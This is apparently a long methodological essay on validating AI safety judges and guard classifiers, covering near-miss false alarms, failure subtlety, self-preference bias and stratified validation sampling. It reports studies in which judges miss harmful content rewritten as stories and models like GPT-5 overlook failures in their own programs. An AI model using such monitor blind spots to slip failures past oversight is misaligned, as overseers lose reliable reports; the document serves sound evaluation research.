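Specificity is one minus the share of acceptable outputs that a judge wrongly flags. In an invented example, a judge wrongly flags 1% of plain acceptable outputs and 15% of near-misses, which are acceptable outputs that look like failures. Near-misses make up 5% of model H's acceptable outputs and 40% of model K's.

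| Per 1,000 acceptable outputs | Model H | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain outputs | 950 | 600 |
| Near-misses | 50 | 400 |
| False alarms on plain outputs (1%) | 9.5 | 6 |
| False alarms on near-misses (15%) | 7.5 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 1.7% | 6.6% |

The judge's specificity is 98.3% on H and 93.4% on K, so its false-positive rate is almost four times as high on K (6.6% versus 1.7%). If the testers had validated the judge only on harmful outputs and plain refusals, they would have estimated that rate at 1% for both models.

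### When failures are rare

When failures are rare, the flagged rate depends mostly on specificity, so a gap in specificity can outweigh any gap in sensitivity. Suppose H and K both fail on 2% of outputs:

| Judge's sensitivity | Flagged rate, H | Flagged rate, K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on both models | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| 0.84 on H, 0.51 on K | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| 1.00 on H, 0 on K | 3.7% | 6.5% |

In the last row, the judge catches all of H's failures and none of K's, the largest possible difference in sensitivity, but K still looks worse. With these false-positive rates, if both models fail equally often and on less than about 4.7% of outputs, K will have the higher flagged rate whatever the judge's sensitivity to each model's failures.

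The same problem affects pass-or-fail tests. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's estimated error rates to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. Suppose the limit on the true failure rate is 1%, the judge's sensitivity is 0.70, and the testers use a pooled false-positive rate of 4.15% for both models. The limit on the flagged rate is then 4.8%. K would exceed it even if it never failed, because false alarms alone would flag 6.6% of its outputs. H could fail on about 4.5% of its outputs and still pass.

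False alarms also accumulate when testers count an attack on a model as successful if the judge flags any of several attempts. If false alarms are independent, ten acceptable outputs from H have a 16% chance of producing at least one, and ten from K have a 50% chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' false positives can substantially inflate the reported success rates of attacks.

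### Why some models produce more near-misses

One reason is safety training. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI trained o3 to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. For GPT-5, it instead used a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score as the reward. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so this training favours safe answers that stay on the subject.

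In one example, a user asks for the exact electrical settings to ignite a pyrotechnic charge remotely. GPT-5 declined to give them but recommended fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers. The older o3 answered in full. When the researchers worded the same request more suspiciously, o3 refused in one line. Both of o3's responses would probably be easy to judge, while GPT-5's is a near-miss.

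An improvement in safety could therefore look like a decline. Suppose retraining model H in this way cuts its failure rate from 4% to 2% but raises the share of near-misses from 5% to 40%. With a sensitivity of 0.70, the flagged rate would rise from 4.4% to 7.9%. Even if the retraining eliminated every failure, the flagged rate would still rise to 6.6%.

Existing models differ in how they avoid harm. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 9,415 risky prompts in Chinese, most of them disguised to get around safety training. Their figures imply that refusals made up about 15% of the safe responses from DeepSeek-V3.2, 41% of those from Kimi-K2.5, and 60% of those from both MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5. The shares are approximate because the researchers identified refusals by keyword and relied on AI models for most of the safety labels, with experts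 checking samples. The remaining safe responses aren't necessarily near-misses.

Yang and colleagues then tested seven guards on the responses to the disguised prompts. Six wrongly flagged between 3% and 15% of the safe responses, and the seventh, PolyGuard, flagged 69%. The type of prompt made a large difference. When prompts cut a sensitive statement into pieces and asked the model to put it back together, the median false-positive rate across the guards was 42%.

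Yang and colleagues break these rates down by guard and by type of prompt, so the rates don't show whether DeepSeek drew more false alarms than Qwen. Fiedler's biology test, in which Mistral Large raised far more false alarms on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, is still the best evidence of such a gap. That test didn't establish whether Gemma 3's correct answers looked more like wrong ones.

### How topic cues mislead judges

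A human check of one AI judge found false alarms on responses much like GPT-5's. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, developed a defence that makes audio-language models, which accept spoken questions, more likely to refuse harmful requests. They used the judge to measure how often attacks succeeded. To check it, annotators labelled 500 responses from five models, some with the defence and some without. The annotators didn't know which model produced a response, whether the defence was on, or what the judge decided.

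| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge caught 98% of the unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones. All 43 wrongly flagged responses clearly refused, then gave harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge was reacting to the topic.

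That seems likely, but the judge may also have been applying a different standard. It was a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), its training labels recorded whether a response fulfilled or refused a request, not whether the response was harmful. The judge could have treated the extra material as partly fulfilling the request.

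Lin and colleagues also argue that because the judge errs towards "unsafe", their results understate how much the defence helps. This would follow if the judge's error rates were the same with and without the defence, since false alarms would then shrink the measured improvement. But the false-positive rate seems to have varied. On one set of harmful questions, the judge flagged only 7.2% of Qwen3-Omni's responses without the defence and 5.2% with it. If a judge does better than chance, its false-positive rate can't exceed the share of responses it flags, so the rate on these responses was probably at most about half the 14% found in the human check. If false alarms were more common without the defence, some of the apparent improvement could come from removing near-misses.

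Fiction can mislead judges in a similar way. In one role-play from the Replika conversations that Ren and colleagues collected, a man drags the user away as a "sacrifice" while the chatbot's character slips out of the room. The human annotator labelled it harmless, but some of the AI judges called it physical aggression. Across 465 harmless conversations, the 20 judges' false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9%, GPT-5.4 at 26% and Mistral Medium 3 at 90%.

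Those rates are probably much higher than the same judges would have on ordinary conversations. Ren and colleagues selected conversations that at least four of six screening models considered unsafe, so most of the harmless ones closely resembled unsafe ones. A single annotator decided the final labels after seeing the AI judges' predictions.

How much near-misses distort a comparison may depend heavily on the choice of judge. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often guards blocked harmful prompts than benign ones. For one text guard, the difference was 87 percentage points with ordinary benign prompts and 22 points with benign prompts chosen to be difficult. For another, it was 80 and 71 points. If each guard saw the same harmful prompts in both comparisons, the false-positive rate was 65 points higher on the difficult prompts for the first guard and 9 points higher for the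 second.

A harmless reply can also look like compliance. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested judges on replies that agree to a harmful request but provide no real help. One judge gave these replies an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though it was explicitly instructed to treat them as harmless. That judge would rate a model as very dangerous if the model often agreed to harmful requests but gave no useful help.

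Some judges are too lenient rather than too strict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all had more missed violations than false alarms with every prompt tested. With one prompt, Fanar missed about 20 violations for every false alarm.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, but its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the others. Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged about 1% but caught only 17% of the harmful ones. The classifier's rankings are therefore more vulnerable to differences in near-misses between models.

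### False alarms in a measured difference

Crayton's study of questions about things that don't exist shows how false alarms can distort a comparison, and the arithmetic is the same whether prompts or models are being compared. The study had 288 responses, 48 from each of six prompt conditions, with eight from each model in every condition. The scorer's false-positive rate was highest in the "Spontaneous" condition and lowest in the "Soft cue" condition.

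| | Spontaneous | Soft cue |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 48 | 48 |
| Unsupported claims, by the reference labels | 27 | 10 |
| Unsupported claims, by the scorer | 34 | 8 |
| False alarms | 7 of 21 | 1 of 38 |
| Missed claims | 0 of 27 | 3 of 10 |

Unsupported claims were 35 percentage points more common in the Spontaneous condition by the reference labels, and 54 points more common by the scorer's measure. False alarms account for two-thirds of the extra 19 points, and missed claims for the rest.

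These two conditions are the extremes of six, so comparing them probably exaggerates the problem. The differences in false-positive rate could also be due to chance (p = 0.105). Another judge might have done better than the scorer. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same Spontaneous responses, it raised one false alarm, compared with the scorer's seven, but it missed two claims.

Some of the false alarms were clearly near-misses. In a condition that told models to assume the thing existed, the scorer raised three, all on responses that declined to answer within the hypothetical or asked for more context. Claude Sonnet 5 also raised three in that condition, all on speculative answers. One judge can evidently clear a near-miss that another flags, but this is only an illustration because it rests on six cases classified by one person.

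The stronger evidence comes from the 300 matched cases, each pairing one model with one question. In these cases, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge had an effect of 9.3 points according to the scorer, but 2.3 according to the reference labels. A second AI rater also put the effect at 2.3 points. Two other comparisons between prompts kept their direction, though one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0 while the other hardly changed.

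Because both raters were AI models, their agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Changing seven of the 600 reference labels would have eliminated the 2.3-point difference.

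## Telling a difference in failures from a preference for a source

When a judge catches 84% of one model's failures and 51% of another's, the second model's failures may be harder to spot, or the judge may grade that model's writing more leniently. Both problems distort the comparison, but they have different remedies. If only the failures differ, testers can measure the judge's sensitivity to each kind of failure once and reuse the figures for other models. If the judge has a source preference, meaning it treats equivalent outputs differently depending on which model wrote them, a sensitivity measured on one model won't apply to another, even for the same kind of failure.

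### The within-stratum test

Testers can tell the two apart by sorting the true failures into groups of similar failures and comparing the judge's sensitivity to each model's failures within each group. If the gap between the models disappears, their different mixes of failures explain it. If a gap remains, either the judge responds to the source or the groups are too broad, so the two models' failures still differ within them.

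In this invented example, 80% of model A's failures are still overt and 80% of model B's are still subtle, but the judge is no longer source-neutral.

| Share of failures flagged | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overt failures | 95% | 85% |
| Subtle failures | 40% | 30% |
| All failures | 84% | 41% |

The overall gap of 43 points has two parts:

gap = sum over strata of (A's share − B's share) × average sensitivity + sum over strata of average share × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B)

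Each average is over the two models. The first part, which comes from the mix of failures, is 0.6 × 0.90 − 0.6 × 0.35, or 33 points. The second part, the difference that remains within the strata, is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 10 points.

Those 10 points may arise because the judge is lenient towards B, or because B's failures within each stratum are harder to catch. Suppose the judge catches 60% of moderately subtle failures and 20% of very subtle ones, whichever model produced them. If A's subtle failures are half of each kind and three-quarters of B's are very subtle, the judge would catch 40% of A's and 30% of B's. A similar split could explain the difference in the overt stratum.

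Both explanations predict the same table, so collecting more failures in the same strata would make the percentages more precise without showing which explanation is right. Finer strata may help, but any gap that remains within them could still have either explanation.

The opposite result isn't conclusive either. A judge's leniency towards B could cancel out if B's failures were slightly more obvious within each stratum.

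### The test as a regression

With many strata or several judges, a regression is more convenient than a table. Among true failures only, the simplest version is:

log-odds of a flag = a + b × subtle + c × B + d × (subtle × B)

"Subtle" is 1 for a subtle failure and 0 for an overt one, and "B" is 1 for model B and 0 for model A. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a flag to the chance of no flag.

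| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Log-odds of a flag for A's overt failures | 2.94 |
| b | Change when A's failure is subtle instead of overt | −3.35 |
| c | Change when an overt failure comes from B instead of A | −1.21 |
| d | How much the change from A to B differs for subtle failures | 0.77 |

For subtle failures, the difference between the models is c + d, or −0.44. The judge is neutral about the source only if both c and d are zero. A tester who looked only at d, the interaction, would miss a preference that is the same size in every stratum. Without the terms for subtlety, c would be −2.02, which combines the effect of the mix of failures with the effect of the source.

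The interaction also depends on the scale. The judge's sensitivity is 10 points lower on B in both strata, so d would be zero in a regression on the probabilities themselves. It isn't zero here because a drop from 95% to 85% changes the odds more than a drop from 40% to 30%.

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used a regression of this kind for quality scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated every answer. The regression predicted each AI judge's score from the human score, with separate terms for the judge's own answers and for those of its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed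 by 0.02 points, about the size of the self-preference.

Each judge needs its own source coefficient, because judges can be biased in opposite directions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) pooled twelve judges in one regression on medical answers. The coefficient for judging one's own output was indistinguishable from zero, partly because judges that favoured their own output offset judges that disfavoured theirs.

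### When only one model has failures in a stratum

If all of A's failures were overt and all of B's were subtle, the data would determine a and the sum b + c + d, but not b, c and d separately. The whole gap could come from subtlety, the source or any combination of the two.

When the overlap is partial, a regression without the interaction still estimates a source effect for every stratum, by assuming that the effect is the same where only B has failures as where both models do. That assumption can't be tested with the data.

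*HALLMARK*, the benchmark of false citations, has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues used language models to write the types of false citation that needed coherent invention, such as realistic but nonexistent papers. They made others by altering real entries, for instance by swapping the author lists of two papers. AI judges often flagged the invented papers and had more trouble with swapped authors, whereas judges that favoured machine-written text would be expected to miss more of the invented papers. This is only weak evidence against a familiarity advantage, because the way an entry was made largely determined its type. A fair test would need machine-written and human-written versions of the same type, and even then a bibliography entry leaves little room for style.

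### The test on real judges

Pombal and colleagues also ran a within-stratum test on programming problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems and then judged whether each program would pass each of the benchmark's tests. The researchers ran the tests to get the true answers. GPT-5 missed 128 of the 337 test failures in its own programs, or 38%. That was about 20 times the average rate at which it missed failures in programs by models from other families, which was 1.9%.

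GPT-5 was also the best programmer of the twelve, so its few mistakes might have been unusually subtle. To check, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately the twelve judges had assessed them on average. Programs that the judges assessed with less than 70% accuracy did account for a larger share of GPT-5's failed tests (65%) than of those of the much weaker Gemma 3 4B (19%). If this difference were the whole explanation, the ratio should have fallen to about 1 within each group.

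| Judges' average accuracy on the program | GPT-5 | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 20.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 50–60% | 13.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 60–70% | 14.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 70–80% | 7.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 80–90% | 0.0 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

GPT-5's ratio stayed far above 1 in three of the four groups. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, fell close to 1 among the hardest programs, where most of that model's failures were.

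The grouping uses the judges' own verdicts, including those of the judge under test, so when GPT-5 wrongly passes its own program, it also pushes that program towards a harder group. The grouping also measures what is hard for the average judge, which may not be what is hard for GPT-5. The intervals treat every failed test as a separate observation, although one faulty program can fail dozens of tests, so the real uncertainty is larger. Sparse groups can also produce absurd figures, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 93, with an interval from 30 to 6,939, for programs assessed with over 90% accuracy.

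A second check included only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to miss its own failure as to miss Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to miss its own as to miss Qwen3 235B's. This holds the test constant but not the bug, since two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

A majority vote of five judges from five families missed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as it missed failures by models outside GPT-5's family. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two judges from other companies also had to be wrong for the panel to miss a failure. GPT-5's failures therefore seem to have been harder for judges in general to catch, and GPT-5 itself seems to have had some additional difficulty catching them.

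That extra difficulty isn't necessarily favouritism. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it again when judging. It would then miss the same mistake in anyone's program, so the mistake is subtle for that judge, but missing it doesn't show that the judge prefers a source.

### Matching failures across models

Matching can separate a shared misunderstanding from favouritism. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, asked judges to choose between two answers to questions with known solutions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other was right. This may not be self-preference, because the judge had already failed to solve these problems and might have chosen any wrong answer over the right one.

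*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a control, which replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the correct answer as the opponent. On average, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answer a 54.1% chance of being the better one and gave the substitute a 34.1% chance. Only the 20-point difference can be a preference for its own work, and it was measured on just 20 questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same subtraction reduced the figure from 32.9% to slightly below zero.

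Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, but this varied a lot. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

Both answers in each match were wrong, but one error may have been harder to spot than the other. Roytburg and colleagues therefore tried accepting only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were consistent but noisier. Even then, one model might reach the same wrong number through more convincing reasoning than another. The effect sizes may also differ for judges that label one output at a time, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference much stronger when judges chose between two outputs.

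### Rewriting outputs

Another approach is to keep the failure the same and change the writing. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. People who hadn't seen the original labels then labelled the new versions, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. The table shows the share of harmful responses each judge missed.

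| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

With 50 harmful responses, each one accounts for 2 points, so WildGuard's increase comes from five responses. The HarmBench classifier's increase is harder to dismiss. If one model tended to answer harmful requests with stories and another with lists, this classifier would miss far more of the first model's failures.

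These results show that style can change detection, but they don't establish that the failures stayed equally subtle. The human labels confirm only that the stories were still harmful, and a story may bury a dangerous instruction among details about the characters. Rewriting can also make failures more obvious. When Waibl and colleagues paraphrased harmful outputs for *BELLS-O*, the paraphrasing removed the first model's hedges, which made some outputs more plainly harmful.

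To reduce this problem, testers can ask experts to rate how hard each version is to recognise, without telling them its source. They can also have the rewriting model produce a version in the original style, so that every output compared has gone through the same process.

With two models, the fullest version of this design puts each model's failures into both models' prose. These results are invented:

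| Share of failures flagged | In A's prose | In B's prose |
|---|---|---|
| A's failures | 84% | 80% |
| B's failures | 55% | 51% |

Here the failures account for 29 of the 33 points between A and B, and the prose accounts for 4. The split is valid only if the rewriting preserves the content.

Testers could instead plant the same mistake in correct answers from both models. This matches the failures more closely, but a planted mistake may not resemble the models' own. Liu and colleagues' test with added and replaced sentences showed that how testers plant the mistake also matters.

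Labels allow a cleaner swap, because testers can change the stated author without changing the output. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-written sentences, so the selections contained no writing by the models. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, eight of the judges showed almost no preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness (0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06). The other two gave nearly everything the same scores, so the researchers left them out of this estimate.

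Telling a judge that a selection was its own, instead of another model's, raised the average rating by about 0.4 points. The increase was almost the same whether or not the claim was true. Story elements have no expert label, though, so the study can't show how naming an author affects how well a judge detects failures.

### Comparing judges from several families

If B's failures are simply harder to see, judges from unrelated families should all miss more of them. If only judges from B's family miss more of them, a preference for the source or a shared misunderstanding is more likely.

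For example, Ministral's detection rate fell by 3 points after Waibl and colleagues paraphrased the harmful prompts that another Mistral model had written. Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts had changed, so the drop on those was probably close to 9 points. No other judge's rate changed materially, so paraphrasing had not just made the prompts harder to recognise. Ministral had flagged more of the other model's prompts in their original wording, so a judge can respond to a source without favouring it.

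The same reasoning applies to the drop in sensitivity that Zhou and colleagues found as the answering model became more capable. Nearly every judge showed it, so a preference for one's own family can't be the main cause. The drop could come from subtler mistakes or from the judges' shared preference for the polished answers of strong models.

Judges from different companies aren't fully independent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels whose members never judge their own outputs, notes earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even outside their own family. So agreement between judges from different families is good evidence against judges favouring their own family, but weaker evidence against a shared taste in style.

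### Is style part of the failure?

A fluent, confident tone can help hide a mistake or sway a judge that would otherwise have detected it. Whether testers should use tone to define strata depends on what they want to know.

If a tester wants to know how likely a failure is to mislead a reader, tone is part of the failure, because people can also overlook a missing case in a well-organised proof. A company deciding whether to retrain its judge wants verdicts that depend on content, so it should treat tone as a separate cue and test the judge on rewritten outputs. If a tester only wants to compare two failure rates, the error in the flagged rates is the same under either explanation.

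The results from *Know Thy Judge* suggest that the story format was mostly a separate cue, since it hardly affected the human labels. But the labelers were reading in order to label, and a hurried reader might have missed more.

Regressions depend on the same choice. Spiliopoulou and colleagues assume that people and AI judges have the same preferences in length and style. If a judge favors its own style more than people do, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. Adjusting for length hardly changed their estimates, but length is only one part of style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the gap between a judge's score and a reference score, and it also identifies text style as one influence on self-preference.

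Testers who do include style in their strata should use features that several models share, such as narrative form or the amount of hedging, so that each stratum has failures from both models to compare.

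## Choosing strata and drawing the validation sample

To detect a spectrum effect, testers need to know both the judge's sensitivity in each stratum and each model's failure mix, as the mixture formula shows. Both come from the validation sample, so testers have to plan the sample to provide them.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Define what counts as a failure and name the strata before looking at any of the judge's verdicts.
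2. Collect outputs from every model in the comparison, run the judge on all of them, and store the verdicts where the experts can't see them.
3. Draw a sample of each model's own outputs that includes unflagged ones, and record the probability that each output had of entering the sample.
4. Have experts label the sample and assign strata without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict.
5. Weight each labelled output by one divided by its sampling probability.
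6. Report the judge's sensitivity in each stratum and each model's failure mix, with intervals and the number of failures behind each figure. Do the same for specificity and acceptable outputs.
7. Search for strata that nobody named, and check any that turn up on new outputs.

Crayton recommends a similar routine for comparing prompts, with one representative sample of the outputs and a separate sample with extra hard cases for finding failures. Under a neutral prompt, the scorer's precision was 96% in the representative sample and 67% in the hard one.

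### Known features and expert judgements

Testers know some features of every output before an expert reads it, such as the prompt's category, the number of conversation turns and the length of the response. They can plan the sample around these features, for instance by taking 300 outputs from each prompt category. They can also count how many of each model's outputs fall in each category. But they don't know what share of each model's failures falls in each category until experts have labelled some of that model's outputs from every category.

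Only an expert can label other features, including how subtle or severe a failure is and the kind of harm in the response itself. Testers can't sample on these directly, so the size of each stratum depends on what the experts find. If a model rarely fails severely, a random sample of its outputs may contain no severe failures.

Experts need written criteria for subtlety, because if they are told only to mark failures that are "hard to spot", they may guess how the judge did. They could record whether a reader needs a calculation or an outside source to see the problem, and how many separate problems the output has. Both seem to affect detection, judging by the false citations in *HALLMARK* and by Liu and colleagues' answers with one or more unsupported passages. Testers can use a small pilot sample to check that the criteria separate the failures the judge catches from those it misses, as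 long as they exclude the pilot outputs from the final estimates.

The number of strata should be small. With 40 failures per model, two equal strata have 20 failures each, while eight have only five each. If the judge catches two of those five, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in that stratum runs from about 5% to 85%.

### Why experts shouldn't see the verdicts

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study in which two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure by reading their charts, which included a chest X-ray. The study found that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only that the cardiologists relied heavily on heart size. Similarly, an expert who sees an AI judge's verdict may rely on it when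 deciding the correct answer, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity will then both look too high.

Knowing the judge's verdict could also influence how experts assign strata. They may be more likely to call a failure subtle if they know the judge missed it, which would exaggerate the difference between the strata. Knowing the model's name could have a similar effect if experts expect a strong model's mistakes to be subtle.

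If testers drop outputs that experts disagree about, or on which the judge gives no clear verdict, an AI judge will probably look more accurate than it is. Kohn and colleagues describe two studies of a bedside ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg, with 146 patients in total, that found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients, required a yes or no on every scan, and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. The first two studies may have left out the unclear scans, which would explain the difference. Dropping unclear outputs could also hide part of a spectrum effect if one model produces more of them than another.

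Even careful experts miss some failures, and this can make a judge look better than it is. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of 212 people with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough according to a combination of tests. A DNA test detected 10 of the 27, or 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, found eight cases, and the DNA test detected five of those, or 62.5%. The DNA test did better against the weaker standard because the infections that culture missed were also harder for the DNA test to find. Experts who overlooked the subtlest failures would inflate an AI judge's detection rate in the same way. A second expert can estimate the size of this problem by rereading some of the outputs that the judge did not flag and the first expert accepted.

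### Why flagged outputs aren't enough

When failures are rare, experts who read a random sample spend most of their time on acceptable outputs. Labelling only the outputs that the judge flagged leaves out every failure that the judge missed, although it seems more efficient. The table shows what testers would find for models A and B, which both fail on 10% of outputs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
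| Outputs flagged, per 1,000 | 102 | 69 |
| True failures among them | 84 (82%) | 51 (74%) |
| Overt share of flagged failures | 90% | 37% |
| Overt share of all failures | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity in the flagged sample | 100% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 84% | 51% |

The judge caught every failure in the flagged sample, so its sensitivity seems to be 100% on both models and the 33-point gap disappears. Its specificity seems to be zero, because it also flagged every acceptable output in the sample. Overt failures make up a larger share of each model's failures in this sample, and for B that share almost doubles.

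Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Kohn and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study of appendicitis in children that found pain in the lower right abdomen in 96% of children with the disease and 95% of those without it. The symptom looks useless in this study because all 1,366 children had had their appendix removed, and children without that pain seldom have the operation. The percentages therefore mostly reflect how doctors choose patients for surgery.

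A sample of flagged cases does measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. Multiplying each model's flagged rate by its precision removes the false alarms and gives 8.4% for A and 5.1% for B. But these rates count only the failures that the judge caught, so B still appears to fail about 40% less often than A.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, from March 2026, is a large study with this limitation. It has 6,642 human labels on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, and the 1B and 27B versions of Gemma. To get harmful responses, the researchers used five attacks, ranging from repeating the plain request to automated searches for a prompt that works. They then compared four judges with the human labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and attack.

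The judges' accuracy averaged close to 50%, which is no better than chance, and varied with the model, the attack and the category of harm. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. The judges and labellers may have disagreed partly because they used different standards. The labellers counted a response as harmful if it complied with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

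The people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The researchers explain that most attempts fail, and that one attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling unflagged responses would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. This was sensible, but it means that every harmless response in the data is one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. Ordinary refusals, which other judges would usually clear, are mostly missing, and so are the harmful responses that StrongREJECT failed to flag. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to a selected spectrum of responses, and the four judges would probably do much better on all the responses. The differences between models also depend partly on which of each model's responses StrongREJECT flagged.

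The data provide stronger evidence about StrongREJECT's own flags. People labelled 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper swaps the two percentages and gives 78% as harmful. That can't be right, because it also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as harmful.) The researchers correct for these false alarms by multiplying the attacks' success rates by precision. As with A and B, this correction leaves out any harmful responses the judge missed.

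### Using sampling probabilities

Testers can still use the judge's flags to save effort, as long as they also label some unflagged outputs and record how they chose them. For example, if model B produces 5,000 outputs, the experts might label every flagged output and a random fifth of the unflagged ones.

| | Outputs | Labelled | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
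| Flagged | 345 | 345 | 255 | 1 | 255 |
| Unflagged | 4,655 | 931 | 49 | 5 | 245 |

The raw counts would put the judge's sensitivity at 255 out of 304, or 84%. This happens to be its true sensitivity on model A, so the spectrum effect would not show up. The weighted counts give the correct figure, 255 out of 500, or 51%. The failure mix needs the same weights, because overt failures are 32% of the failures in the sample (96 of 304) but 20% after weighting.

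The enriched sample is only slightly more precise than a random one. Its 95% margin of error for sensitivity is about 7.6 points, compared with about 8.7 for a random sample of the same size (1,276 labels). Most of the uncertainty comes from the 49 unflagged failures, because each counts five times. Testers could find more such failures by sampling more heavily from the unflagged outputs that a different judge flags. Weighting can correct for this too, but only if every output has some chance of selection, which a flagged-only sample does not give to unflagged outputs.

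### How many failures the sample needs

The number of true failures in the sample limits what testers can learn about sensitivity, however many outputs they label. The following calculations use the normal approximation and assume a random sample of independent outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two sensitivities, s₁ and s₂, at the 5% significance level, testers need about this many failures from each model:

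failures per model = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] ÷ (s₁ − s₂)²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The judge's sensitivity is 0.84 on A and 0.51 on B, so the formula gives 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.250) ÷ 0.109, or about 28 failures per model.

To estimate a single sensitivity s to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, they need:

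failures = 1.96² × s(1 − s) ÷ m²

The judge's sensitivity to subtle failures is 0.40, and estimating it to within 0.10 takes about 92 subtle failures. Checking whether the judge is source-neutral takes a much larger sample. If it caught 40% of A's subtle failures and 30% of B's, detecting that gap would take about 350 subtle failures from each model (7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01).

The next table converts these figures into random outputs. The models' failure mixes stay fixed, with subtle failures making up 20% of A's failures and 80% of B's.

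| Aim | Failures needed | Outputs to label if 10% fail | Outputs to label if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell 0.84 from 0.51 overall | 28 per model | 280 per model | 2,800 per model |
| Estimate 0.40 to within 0.10 | 92 subtle | 1,150 from B, or 4,600 from A | 11,500 from B, or 46,000 from A |
| Tell 0.40 from 0.30 among subtle failures | 350 subtle per model | 4,400 from B and 17,500 from A | 44,000 from B and 175,000 from A |

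A fairly small sample can therefore be enough to detect that a judge is less sensitive to one model's failures, but finding out why takes a large one. A sample with 28 failures per model would also give only a rough estimate of the failure mix, with a margin of about 15 points on A's overt share. If testers assume that the judge is source-neutral, they can combine both models' subtle failures and reach 92 much sooner. But few testers will be able to collect a sample large enough to rule out a 10-point violation of that assumption.

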